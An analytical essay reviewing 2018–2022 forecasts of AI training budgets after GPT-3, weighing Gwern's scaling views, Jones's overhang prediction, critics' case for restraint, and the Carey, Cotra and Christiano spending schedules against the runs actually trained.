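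DeepMind had the long-term ambition that Gwern found missing at Google Brain, but a different theory of how to achieve it. This theory, which he called the weak scaling hypothesis, holds that general intelligence requires researchers to find the right algorithms, roughly one for each module of a mammal's brain, and that each module will then need a lot of computing. On this theory, a laboratory spends heavily only after someone has found a method that works on a hard problem, as DeepMind did with its Go and StarCraft programs. Gwern expected DeepMind to continue this way for another decade or two, since Google's money was secure and its managers believed that nobody could easily copy their staff and code. He attributed the view mainly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and was unsure whether Shane Legg, another founder, shared it.

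He dismissed Facebook's AI laboratory and Tesla as "irrelevant and uninterested" without further argument. He called Chinese companies "a question mark". Baidu had published an early paper on scaling, but he thought easy money for surveillance and online shopping had drawn effort away from other areas.

OpenAI had far less money than Google's laboratories, and Gwern thought this made it bolder. It could not beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by betting that scale alone would work. If it worked, each success would raise the money for a larger model. He also thought the original nonprofit had set up a for-profit subsidiary because it needed investors to pay for the computing.

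Gwern inferred all of this as an outsider, from published models and the scorn for scaling that he saw researchers express on Twitter. His strongest evidence was that by 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody else had published a dense model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. But five months is little time to assemble a cluster and train on it, and a laboratory working in secret would have looked the same from outside. Internal company records that came out later are a better test. Gwern also said little about what managers at Microsoft and Amazon believed, although those companies' budgets were two of the three in Jones's sum. He did credit a Microsoft team with software for trillion-parameter training.

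### Why he expected no arms race

Gwern asked whether any organization would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the 1957 Soviet satellite launch that pushed the United States into a space race. He doubted that many would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", although Jones had forecast the opposite from nearly the same figures.

Gwern himself quoted a good argument for Jones's side. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had written that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that people who know a problem has an answer are halfway to solving it. OpenAI had given away the equivalent secret by publishing GPT-3. Gwern agreed that competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily if they wished, but expected them to be too set in their ways to try until it was too late. Researchers who accepted the result would have to admit that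 their own elaborate methods were a dead end and then ask for tens of millions of dollars, so it was easier to dismiss the result in a tweet.

A commenter on Jones's post compared the technology companies to established carmakers, which had been slow to switch to electric cars even though any car executive in the previous 15 years could have thought that the future was electric. The analogy makes a long delay plausible, but the carmakers did eventually move, and Gwern's 2020 account gave no way to estimate when the technology companies would.

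### The overhang that GPT-3 used up

In September 2021 Gwern answered a question about whether GPT-3 had exhausted the hardware overhang, so that progress would now depend on better chips. He said it had exhausted only the computing power that a company can buy with a small industrial research budget. Others had imitated GPT-3 and caught up, he argued, but nobody had built anything 100 times larger, because nobody with authority at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling or felt that time was short. He included OpenAI in this criticism because he thought it had become complacent while turning into a software business.

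A research group might find $5 million in its own budget, but hardly $500 million, so it has to convince people higher up in the company each time it wants to increase scale. Gwern still thought the sums small, and joked that far larger models would cost a tenth of a failed drug candidate or a thousandth of a failed European fusion reactor, meaning ITER. By his own earlier ratio, though, a thousandth of ITER's cost would pay for only about five GPT-3s, and a run 100 times the size of GPT-3 would take about 2%. That spring, Jones still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but he wrote that convincing the people who controlled the money was "apparently much harder than I thought."

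Gwern counted several other overhangs that GPT-3 had left in place, such as the way costs halve every year or two, and said that many of them were growing. His "neural net overhang", the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it, also remained, and he put that ratio in the millions. He pointed out that besides running copies of a finished model, its owner can adapt it to new jobs with a few examples or use it to train a much smaller model that does nearly as well. The second attempt is also cheaper than the first. When OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 from scratch, the new version needed 20% of the original training and won 98% of its games against the old one. A company that hesitated over the price of one run was therefore also giving up cheap copies and cheaper successors, though it had to pay for the first model to get them.

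### What he revised

The companies Gwern had called too hidebound ever to admit fault changed course within two years, and by May 2022 he acknowledged that much of the diagnosis was out of date. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he wrote that several organizations had trained their own versions of GPT-3, that Facebook was releasing one to the public, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were both prioritizing scaling. He added under Jones's post that DeepMind had changed its mind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly. Facebook's laboratory still puzzled him. Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, continued to scoff at scaling, and Gwern thought the group was taking it up grudgingly because nothing else produced results worth publishing.

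However, he did not adopt Jones's position. He still thought most researchers ignored or disliked scaling, and he predicted only modest spending for 2022 to 2024, with $10 million training runs becoming an increasingly ordinary operating expense. That is about twice what GPT-3 cost to train, and a hundredth of the $1 billion that Jones had thought plausible in 2020. He also no longer expected dense networks to keep getting larger. DeepMind's new Chinchilla scaling laws had shown that the largest models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, so he expected Google's PaLM to remain the largest dense model by parameter count.

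Gwern also predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. They would use the models behind the scenes to rank search results or answer questions, and startups would produce the striking applications. In a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction. In his view ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the Sputnik moment that GPT-3 had not been, and it panicked the large companies into dropping their caution. Google's chief executive ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and concentrate on a competitor. Gwern said he did not feel bad about the error, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen that a somewhat better model with a convenient web page would become so popular. That is a fair excuse for missing the date, but it also means that his theory could explain why companies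 held back without showing what would change their minds.

In the 2020 essay, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would calmly discuss ideas that then seemed absurd, such as training a model 100 times larger on text, video and robot data and then having it learn thousands of tasks, including coding. An editorial note beside the question, dated 19 October 2025, reads "Roughly, yes." But by Gwern's own account, ChatGPT set off the race, 30 months after the GPT-3 paper.

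## The case that the companies were right to hold back

Gwern attributed the companies' restraint to a lack of conviction, but other people who read the GPT-3 paper in 2020 thought restraint was sensible. They doubted that any product could pay for a much larger model and suspected that a better design would soon outperform it. Some expected the gains from size to shrink just beyond GPT-3, and some expected rivals to copy whatever worked.

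### First reactions

Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*, a digest of reactions from summer 2020, includes several deflating tweets by people who knew the field. Sam Altman, whose company built the model, wrote that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 sometimes made very silly mistakes. Julian Togelius, who researches AI at New York University, compared it to a clever student bluffing through an exam without having done the reading. Anders Sandberg of Oxford called it "dumb as a pile of rocks", but his point was that piles of rocks could apparently do many things people had thought required intelligence.

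These remarks describe the existing model, so they offer little help in deciding whether to build one 100 times larger. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, did address the design, writing that a transformer spends a fixed amount of computing on each token, so it can't "think for a while" and can't learn many algorithms. But he thought progress on this was likely. Gwern gave little weight to any of these opinions. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens, learned nothing from failed predictions, and would say the same things in public whether or not scaling worked. If so, their scepticism was weak evidence against a larger run, but an executive also had no experts to rely on in favour of one.

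The most detailed criticism came from nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger with practical experience of machine learning, who published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* within days of the model's publication. He liked GPT-2 and had built a chatbot on it, but he complained that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2 and that several groups had already shown that bigger transformers do better. One commenter replied that he had known of those results but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and had expected some hidden catch. After GPT-3, the commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60% to 90%, but his estimate of the chance that transformative AI was less than five years away rose only from about 20% to 30%. Even for this impressed reader, the paper was much better evidence that scaling worked than of what it would be worth.

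### No product to pay for it

A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang* made the business case for restraint. He was not sure what Google would use GPT-3 for. He thought it was probably much more expensive than Gmail's existing text prediction, and the extra accuracy might add little. Google could perhaps rent it out through its cloud business, but he doubted that the market was large enough to be worth Google's time. He also wondered how many people at Google could approve spending $15 million, Jones's figure for GPT-3 with labour included, since at least one of them would have to believe in that market. A run 100 times larger would need approval from much higher up.

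Google was also already using a cheaper model in its search engine. BERT, a language model from 2018, had about 300 million parameters, roughly one six-hundredth as many as GPT-3. A larger model had to improve on BERT by enough to justify its extra cost.

Outside customers also had a cheaper alternative in fine-tuning small models. nostalgebraist said that in his own work, spending a few days preparing labelled examples and fine-tuning a small model gave better results than anything he could do without that work. Few-shot prompting avoided those days of work, but it took time to get right, usually performed worse and needed vastly more computing. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed who had early access to GPT-3, trained it on his own tweets and judged only 30% to 40% of its output usable, according to Lambda. He thought that a programmer who needs three tries to get working code from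 the model might as well write it themselves.

Gwern replied that the obvious use was text embeddings for search and advertising. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, which lets a program match a search to a web page or an advertisement to a reader. He granted that Google surely used neural networks for this already, but said that at its scale better embeddings should be worth billions.

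Gwern did not work out the running cost, which matters more here than the training cost. Reading a page should cost no more than writing one, so Jones's rate of 500 pages per dollar gives an upper limit of $2 million for a billion one-page advertisements. If hardware costs 31 times as much as electricity, as it does for a V100 written off over a year, the rate falls to about 80 pages per dollar and the bill rises to $12 million. Either sum is small for Google. For a web index of 100 billion pages, however, the same rates give $200 million and $1.2 billion, and Google would have to pay again as pages changed. A smaller model trained to imitate GPT-3 would be far cheaper to run. Gwern's answer therefore showed that a use existed, at least in advertising, but he did not estimate how much better the matches would be, and a gain of billions depends on that improvement.

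nostalgebraist later withdrew part of his criticism. He had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting as a practical technique, and that OpenAI reported the results only to show what the model was like. When OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside programmers as a service they could instruct in plain language, it "blindsided" him.

### A better design might beat size

The commenter who doubted the market also thought that Google was probably looking for better architectures and that it was too early to scale up the existing ones. Gwern himself supplied good evidence for this in the discussion under *Are we in an AI overhang*, where he wrote that GPT-3's design was not even close to the best transformer available. Someone had just tested XLNet, a year-old design that can carry information forward from text outside its window, and found that a version with 0.4 billion parameters matched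 a GPT-3 model with about 5 billion on one few-shot task.

This is a single test on small models, and using fewer parameters doesn't always save money. Gwern pointed out that the better designs can be slower to train on existing chips. Google's GShard instead used a cruder design that wasted parameters but ran efficiently.

A company that waited could train an equally capable model for less. Gwern had cited an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was halving every 16 months. At that rate, a $500 million run in mid-2020 would cost $250 million by late 2021, even if chips got no cheaper. Waiting would save an average of about $16 million a month, so going first made sense only if having the model early was worth more than that.

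One reply was that if enlarging existing models 10,000-fold might lead to something close to human-level AI, it made no sense to look for better architectures first. This persuades only people who already accept that premise. A better reply is that a company could do both. A single $500 million run would have cost about 2% of what Alphabet spent on research in 2019, leaving plenty for work on new designs, and any improvement could go into the next large run.

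Another commenter thought that AI still depended on specific breakthroughs, so extra money would bring diminishing returns. GPT-3 was a counterexample, because OpenAI spent more on almost the same design and got a much better model.

### A crossover just past GPT-3

The technical argument for restraint came from the same scaling paper that had encouraged OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues had measured two limits on a model's loss. The first is the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute by dividing it well between a larger network and more text. The second is the lowest loss a network of any size can reach by learning from a given amount of text.

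The limits conflict because the paper advised developers to spend nearly all extra compute on the network. Under that advice, the amount of text grows slowly:

tokens ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26,

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3's 3,640, this gives about 340 billion tokens, close to the 300 billion that OpenAI used. Since so little text is added, the loss that the text allows falls only as C^−0.03, while the compute formula promises C^−0.05. Eventually the formula promises a lower loss than the text can support. This crossover is the breakdown at 10,000 petaflop/s-days that had worried Jones, and Kaplan and colleagues put the loss there at about 1.7. GPT-3's own loss was 1.73.

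nostalgebraist's *the scaling inconsistency*, a post from late 2020, explains the conflict by comparing text to a quarry and the network to the machine that digs it. A small network gets only a fraction of the available information out of a passage the first time it reads it. Enlarging the network raises that fraction, and for models up to GPT-3 this was a cheaper way to learn more than reading further text. But no network can get more than 100% of what a passage contains. Once the first reading yields nearly everything, the only way to learn more is to find a bigger quarry. In OpenAI's newer measurements, GPT-3's learning curve already ran close to the limit set by the text. He concluded that developers would soon have to spend their extra compute on data, and that enlarging transformers on text alone would not be productive much past GPT-3. He added that he might be wrong, and that none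 of this made the scaling hypothesis false.

Gwern fairly objected that the crossover was very vague, since the two curves fall at such similar rates that a 5% error in the height of either curve moves their meeting point by a factor of seven or more. But Kaplan and colleagues gave an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction (1,000 to 100,000), and Gwern's range of 10,000 to a million is ten times higher at both ends. He had a reason to drop the low end, since GPT-3 had passed 1,000 and still followed the old trend. His reason for raising the high end, GPT-3's longer context window, was a guess.

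Even his own range is not very reassuring about a run 100 times the size of GPT-3, which would use 364,000 petaflop/s-days. If the crossover is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude within the range, there is a 78% chance that it comes before 364,000. For a run ten times the size of GPT-3, the chance is 28%.

How much a company's returns shrink past the crossover depends on how it scales. On the old trend, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 21%. Past the crossover, a company that kept following the old advice would cut the loss by only about 13%. If it instead increased its text and its network in step, the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured imply that the loss would scale as C^−0.042, a cut of 18%. That is only slightly worse than the old trend, but the company would need about 2.3 trillion tokens of text, nearly eight times as many as GPT-3 was trained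 on.

In 2020 it was not obvious where that text would come from. *the scaling inconsistency* puts the whole of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 410 billion tokens, and notes that this might as well be all the text there is. nostalgebraist therefore expected a smarter successor to GPT-3 to need images or other data as well. A commenter disagreed and pointed to GitHub, where programmers share code but also arguments, bug reports and even banned books. He also proposed using a small model to filter out passages of Common Crawl that were too easy to predict. Someone objected that filtering helps only a developer with more text than it can use, and GPT-3 had already processed nearly as many tokens in training as Common Crawl contains.

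Kaplan and colleagues also raised a worse possibility, that a loss of 1.7 was close to the unpredictability of language itself, which would leave models almost nothing more to learn from text. OpenAI's follow-up paper later in 2020 could not settle this, because even GPT-3's results gave no meaningful estimate of that unpredictability. The argument about how to balance the amount of text against the size of the network held up well, and DeepMind's 2022 revision of the scaling laws recommended considerably more text for a given network size.

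### Flat lines on the benchmarks

nostalgebraist also thought that the benchmark results gave little reason to go bigger. On many of the individual tests, he argued, few-shot accuracy had levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well short of what fine-tuned models scored. He listed most of the reading comprehension tests and a test of common-sense physics among these. On others the scores jumped around so much that the return to size might be large or close to zero. He accepted that translation and a few other tasks were still improving.

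A commenter called dxu replied that a flat curve can precede a jump. GPT-3's arithmetic hardly improved up to 6.7 billion parameters and then improved quickly, and dxu listed seven more tasks with a similar pattern. nostalgebraist rechecked the graphs and decided that most of the jumps could not be told apart from noise. With only eight model sizes, neither could prove the point. Another user weakened nostalgebraist's case with a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Rewording the prompt was enough to close half of GPT-3's gap, so some of the flat lines reflected poor prompts as well as the model's limits.

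*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projects the scores forward on S-shaped curves, which rise steeply in the middle and flatten near the maximum. It says the projections are more likely to underestimate larger models than to overestimate them, because the curves still looked quite linear, but calls this speculation. nostalgebraist was still unconvinced in 2021, when he complained in *larger language models may disappoint you* that everyone else seemed either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

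### Rivals could copy the result

Jones himself had listed competition as a limit, but thought it would matter only in the longer run. The record up to 2020 suggested it could matter sooner. According to commenters on *Are we in an AI overhang*, Google Brain had needed only half a year to produce T5, which was about eight times the size of GPT-2. Hobbyists using computing time donated by Google had twice reproduced GPT-2, and open-source groups and East Asian companies had built their own versions of DeepMind's Go program. Woolf saw the same problem for customers, since everyone who built a product on GPT-3 was using the same model and nobody gained an advantage from it.

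One commenter could not decide what kind of market would result. The first company to train a huge model might be so far ahead that nobody else would bother, or a few companies might stay ahead by reinvesting their income, as search companies had done. He noted that building a search engine gets cheaper every year, but "good luck competing with Google".

Gwern's own position somewhat strengthens the case for restraint. If competitors could copy GPT-3 as easily as he thought, hidden know-how aside, Google could let OpenAI take the risk, see whether anyone would pay for the result, and then build its own for less. His doubt that the companies would move in time is an objection to their execution, since waiting is a sound strategy for a company that can move quickly when it has to.

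### The billion-dollar bet

The reader of *Are we in an AI overhang* who gave Google a 30% chance of being right combined several of these doubts. He wrote that massive computing power would have improved the AI methods of 1997 without necessarily making them useful. He also imagined a self-driving system that cost $20 billion to train and asked whether its owner could earn the money back before competitors caught up.

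Jones answered that the other 70% still justified staking $1 billion on a trillion-dollar technology, which values the bet at $700 billion. But the reader's 70% was the chance that scaling would prove useful, and Jones used it as the chance that one particular company would get there first. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all followed his advice, they could not each have had a 70% chance of winning. He also didn't say in his reply how long the winner would stay ahead, which was the point of the self-driving example.

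A small calculation puts both back in. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model, and that if the model works, the first company to have one earns $5 billion a year in profit until rivals catch up and competition removes the profit. The expected return is

chance that it works × chance of being first × $5 billion × years of lead − $1 billion.

With a 70% chance, no competitors and a one-year lead, this is 0.7 × 1 × 5 × 1 − 1 = $2.5 billion. The table varies these assumptions. When three companies race, each has a one-in-three chance of being first. The shorter lead is half a year, which is how long T5 took.

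| Chance that it works | Companies racing | Return with a one-year lead | Return with a six-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 | +$2.5 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| 70% | 3 | +$0.17 billion | −$0.42 billion |
| 30% | 1 | +$0.5 billion | −$0.25 billion |
| 30% | 3 | −$0.5 billion | −$0.75 billion |

Half of these bets lose money, but the results depend most on the size of the prize. A technology worth $1 trillion, valued at 20 times its yearly profit, would earn $50 billion a year. At that profit, every bet in the table makes money, and the worst makes $1.5 billion. Jones was right if the prize was anywhere near as large as he said, but in 2020 the evidence for its size was demonstrations and a service that did not yet have a published price.

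The table understates the case for spending because it includes no profit for the winner after others catch up, and a company with loyal customers might keep some. It also leaves out the cost of doing nothing. A company that depended on search advertising could lose more from a rival's success than from a failed training run.

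## Forecasts that spending would rise steadily

Jones expected spending to jump, and Gwern expected most companies to hold back. Between 2018 and 2020, other forecasters predicted that training budgets had plenty of room to grow and that companies would raise them over several years as each model succeeded. They disagreed widely about the pace, with one calculation putting a $1 billion training run around the end of 2020 and another in 2025.

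### The trend before GPT-3

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, estimates that the computing used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 onwards, or grew roughly tenfold a year. It increased more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, while Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* and used by Jones.

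Better chips explained only part of this growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the runs used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100, and adding more brought little benefit until engineers found new ways to divide up the work. On this account, budgets rose as technical limits eased. Jones, by contrast, thought the money was already available and would be spent once somebody noticed what it could buy.

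OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years". The largest runs used hardware that had cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, so they could move some of those chips to training or afford to buy far more. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually but did not say at what sum.

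The same data also support a gloomier reading. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that if computing had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised, and the growth was harder to sustain.

### How long anyone could afford it

Two months after OpenAI published the trend, Ryan Carey estimated how fast spending was rising. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from AlphaGo Zero, which he guessed had cost about $10 million in computing, including the experiments before the final run. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years while its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he concluded that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

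That range is slightly off because Carey treated 0.97 years per tenfold increase in compute as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and its price falls by 0.08 to 0.25. Spending therefore grows by 0.78 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, which is six- to ninefold a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years. The correction brings his dates forward by a few months at most.

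Carey then estimated when the trend would reach the limits of what companies and governments could spend. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, since Amazon and Google each had a research and development budget of about that size. The trend would reach that limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. For the American government, he assumed a limit of 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, which the trend would reach in five to six years. He cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, which cost nearly 1% of one year's GDP over its three years.

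Carey compared research budgets with training costs two years before Jones did. Jones used the budgets to show how much a company could spend at once, while Carey used them to show when growth would have to stop. Carey called his figures upper bounds, since the trend could end sooner if AI turned out to be less useful than people hoped. He thought it was bold of Greg Brockman of OpenAI to tell a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years, because by then no private company could have kept up.

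He did not give a date for a $1 billion run, but his figures imply one. Growing from $10 million to $1 billion takes two tenfold increases, or 2.3 to 2.8 years at his rates, which puts the run between late 2020 and spring 2021. If the starting figure covers only AlphaGo Zero's final run, which Carey put at around $3 million, the date is seven to nine months later.

### Why a gap should close in steps

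Extrapolation doesn't explain why spending should grow smoothly. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) gave a reason, although he was writing about the arrival of very powerful AI, not budgets. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already change the world, so the change would be well under way before the better one arrived. This reasoning underlies the "slow takeoff" that Jones borrowed for his more extreme scenario.

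For training runs, the argument is that nobody will go straight from $5 million to $500 million, because somebody will try $50 million first. If the $50 million model earns money or shows new abilities, its owner can raise the next sum more easily, and competitors will see the result too.

A small calculation shows why the intermediate step is attractive. Suppose a company wants a $500 million model and can test the idea with a $50 million one. If p is the chance that the smaller model justifies going on, the expected cost of proceeding in two steps is

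$50 million + p × $500 million.

This is less than $500 million whenever p is below 90%, so skipping the test saves money only if a company is more than 90% sure of the result. But the test takes time, which a rival may use to get ahead. Jones's argument for a jump therefore depends on either great confidence in the result or a large penalty for arriving late.

In 2021 Christiano made the point in terms of revenue. He thought it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion on a model and then earn $100 billion a year from it. Jones's bet comes close to this, since his trillion-dollar technology might earn $50 billion a year. Christiano thought that if a $1 billion model could earn that much, somebody would already have spent $100 million on one and earned billions. This objection holds only if someone was looking for the smaller opportunity, and Jones claimed that the people with money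 had not been looking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who expected a much more abrupt change, challenged the mechanism in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange that went through *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage. He objected that the slightly worse AI might not persuade a boardroom to put $100 million into scaling. A weaker model might not impress the people who control the money, and the next model might then impress them so much that they skip several steps. Gwern's account of Google was similar, except that he did not expect even GPT-3 to change minds there.

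Christiano was also uncertain, giving a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Cotra's schedule

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote an explicit schedule for the rise in spending. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, which she defined in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, enough to make economic growth ten times faster. She announced her results in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and said she had written most of the report before July 2020, and so before Jones's post.

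Her model estimates how much computing it would take to train a transformative system, using comparisons with biology such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. It then estimates when somebody could afford that much, which depends on how fast chips get cheaper, how fast algorithms improve, and how much a company or government would spend on one training run. Her best-guess inputs gave a probability of about 46% that this would happen by 2050.

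For spending she assumed the following:

- The most expensive run would cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021.
- It would cost $1 billion in 2025.
- After that its cost would double every two to two and a half years. She reasoned to about two years for the period up to 2040, and the model itself used 2.5.
- Spending would level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and then grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

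Cotra's ceiling is the same share of GDP as Carey's, and she also had the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in mind, but she expected spending to reach it much later. If the United States, whose GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, remains the largest economy, the cost of a training run, starting at $1 billion in 2025 and doubling every 2.5 years, would reach the ceiling around 2047. Carey's trend would have reached it by 2024.

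Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with those of other forecasters, quotes two assumptions that matter for checking the schedule. Cotra was forecasting when a company would finish a training run, and she expected some delay before the public heard of it. She also guessed that the largest unpublished run had already used two to eight times as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, and had cost $2 million to $8 million. AlphaStar took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3 took 2.4 times as much, which is near the bottom of Cotra's range for the unpublished run.

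Cotra's schedule also includes some catching up. Spending rises from $2–8 million to $20 million by the end of 2020, an increase of 2.5 to 10 times in well under a year, and then quadruples in 2021. It grows by roughly two or two and a half times a year from then until 2025, and by about a third a year afterwards. Cotra therefore agreed with Jones that companies could justify spending more than they did in 2020, but she expected them to take five years to reach the sum he thought plausible immediately.

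Even in her later, slower phase, compute would grow a lot. A technical adviser told her that the performance a dollar buys might double every 2 to 2.5 years. If spending doubled every 2.5 years, compute would then double every 13 to 15 months, about a quarter as fast as OpenAI's trend.

### Dates and sizes of steps

The table compares the forecasts by the cost of the largest run at the end of 2021, near the end of Jones's 18 months, and by the date of the first $1 billion run. The figures for Carey come from extending his trend, which he did not claim would last. Jones's figure for 2021 is 100 times GPT-3's $5 million.

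| Forecast | Largest run at the end of 2021 | First $1 billion run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carey, pricing OpenAI's trend | $3 billion to $12 billion | Late 2020 to spring 2021 |
| Jones | $500 million | By January 2022 |
| Cotra | $80 million | 2025 |
| Christiano | No figure | No date |
| Gwern | No figure | No date; in 2022 he expected $10 million runs to become ordinary by 2024 |

Read literally, the old trend implied a more aggressive forecast than Jones's. But it had already broken down. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* pointed out that the largest runs had doubled in size less than once between 2018 and 2021. Getting back to the trend line at that point would have taken a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, and Jones was predicting a run of just that size. Had it happened, a chart starting in 2012 would have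 shown AI spending returning to its earlier path after a pause, though the same run would have looked like a sharp jump compared with GPT-3.

A $1 billion run alone would therefore not settle the argument between Jones and the gradualists. The growth rate and the size of each step are better tests. Jones's hundredfold increase in 18 months is about 21-fold a year, whereas Cotra expected fourfold growth in 2021 and slower growth after that. Jones also expected companies to go straight from GPT-3 to a run 100 times larger. A gradualist would expect at least one run in between, perhaps three to ten times the size of GPT-3, and some income from it before anyone paid for the next.

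Christiano guessed that the machine translation market was worth something like $100 million a year and would roughly double each year rather than grow tenfold. He expected most of its total growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, to come in years when it less than tripled. By the same test, Jones was closer to right about training budgets if most of their growth since 2020 came in one or two enormous years, even if his date was wrong.

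### GPT-3 as a counterexample

GPT-3 does not fit the gradual view well, because it had ten times as many parameters as the largest dense model before it, which Microsoft had published only three months earlier. If someone always tries the smaller step first, someone should have trained a dense model of 50 billion parameters in between, but nobody had published one. The company that took the larger step, OpenAI, was also far smaller than Google or Microsoft, which could have afforded it more easily.

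One reply is that GPT-3 was a large step in computing only among language models. DeepMind had used about half as much computing on AlphaGo Zero more than two years earlier, so GPT-3 was a modest increase for AI as a whole, and it came later than the 2018 trend would have predicted. A defender of the gradual view added that GPT-3's loss had followed a scaling law OpenAI had already measured, so any break from the past would have to be in the amount of money spent, which outsiders can estimate in advance. But a smooth fall in loss can still bring a jump in ability, as it had with few-shot learning.

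Another objection was that Cotra mostly assumed spending would not jump suddenly, without checking which companies or governments might be willing to make such a jump. The defender replied that even a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, running for five years and finishing the next day, would cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times the roughly $100 million he attributed to existing projects. A sudden increase of that size would equal slightly under four years of growth on OpenAI's trend, which he did not consider a large break.

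How big a jump such a project would be depends heavily on the choice of trend. A 10,000-fold increase is about 13 doublings, which would take 33 years at Cotra's slower rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, the rate under dispute. Even the hundredfold increase that Jones expected would take almost 17 years at that rate, though Cotra's faster growth before 2025 shortens this considerably for a run started in 2020.

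Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky's views implied. Yudkowsky replied that being unsurprised counts for little unless one made the prediction beforehand, and he credited Dario Amodei with having done so. Neither *Takeoff speeds* nor OpenAI's 2018 post contains a forecast about language models that GPT-3 could have confirmed or refuted.

The source of OpenAI's money fits the gradual view better than the amount does. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, a few months after GPT-2, so a large company raised its stake after seeing a smaller model work. But that sum could have paid for GPT-3's final run 200 times over, and Microsoft gave it to a partner that chose how much to risk on a single model. Once a small laboratory controls that much money, how much it spends on its next model depends on what a few people there believe,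 and Cotra's schedule did not account for that.

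## How fast training runs grew after GPT-3

In April 2021, nine months after Jones's post, a reader asked him what had happened to the prediction. The reader had found models with many more parameters than GPT-3, but no publicised run that used close to 100 times its computing. Jones agreed. He called his post "shrill", regretted not making more concrete predictions, and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He now thought a hundredfold run within his 18-month limit was very unlikely, though he still saw a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a run ten times the size of GPT-3.

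He also explained his mistake. GPT-3 had made him drop everything and move his career into AI safety, and he had assumed that others would react similarly. He knew of nobody else who had done the same, even in circles where he would have expected it. He had in effect predicted the behaviour of Google's managers from his own. He added that he was not unhappy about the result.

### The first eighteen months

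The tenfold run did not appear in time either. The reader was thinking of Switch Transformer, which Google published in January 2021. It had about 1.5 trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as GPT-3. But it was a mixture-of-experts model like GShard, and Patterson and colleagues estimated that training it took only 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter as much as GPT-3.

Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, a dense model with 530 billion parameters trained on 270 billion tokens. DeepMind announced Gopher in December, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP for Megatron-Turing NLG and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, or 2.7 and 1.6 times GPT-3's compute. When Jones's 18 months ended in January 2022, the largest public run had used less than three times GPT-3's compute. Google's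 PaLM came three months later, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, and used eight times GPT-3's compute.

Counting the 18 months from Jones's reply is more generous to him and moves the deadline to October 2022. PaLM was still the largest run that anyone had revealed by then, but OpenAI had already trained a much larger model. Cottier and colleagues date the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, seven months before OpenAI announced it, and its estimated size is 67 times GPT-3's. Jones's prediction was therefore much less wrong about the runs companies were training than about the runs they had revealed. About seven months after his original deadline, a company had finished a run two-thirds of the size he predicted, though it was OpenAI and he had named Google and Facebook.

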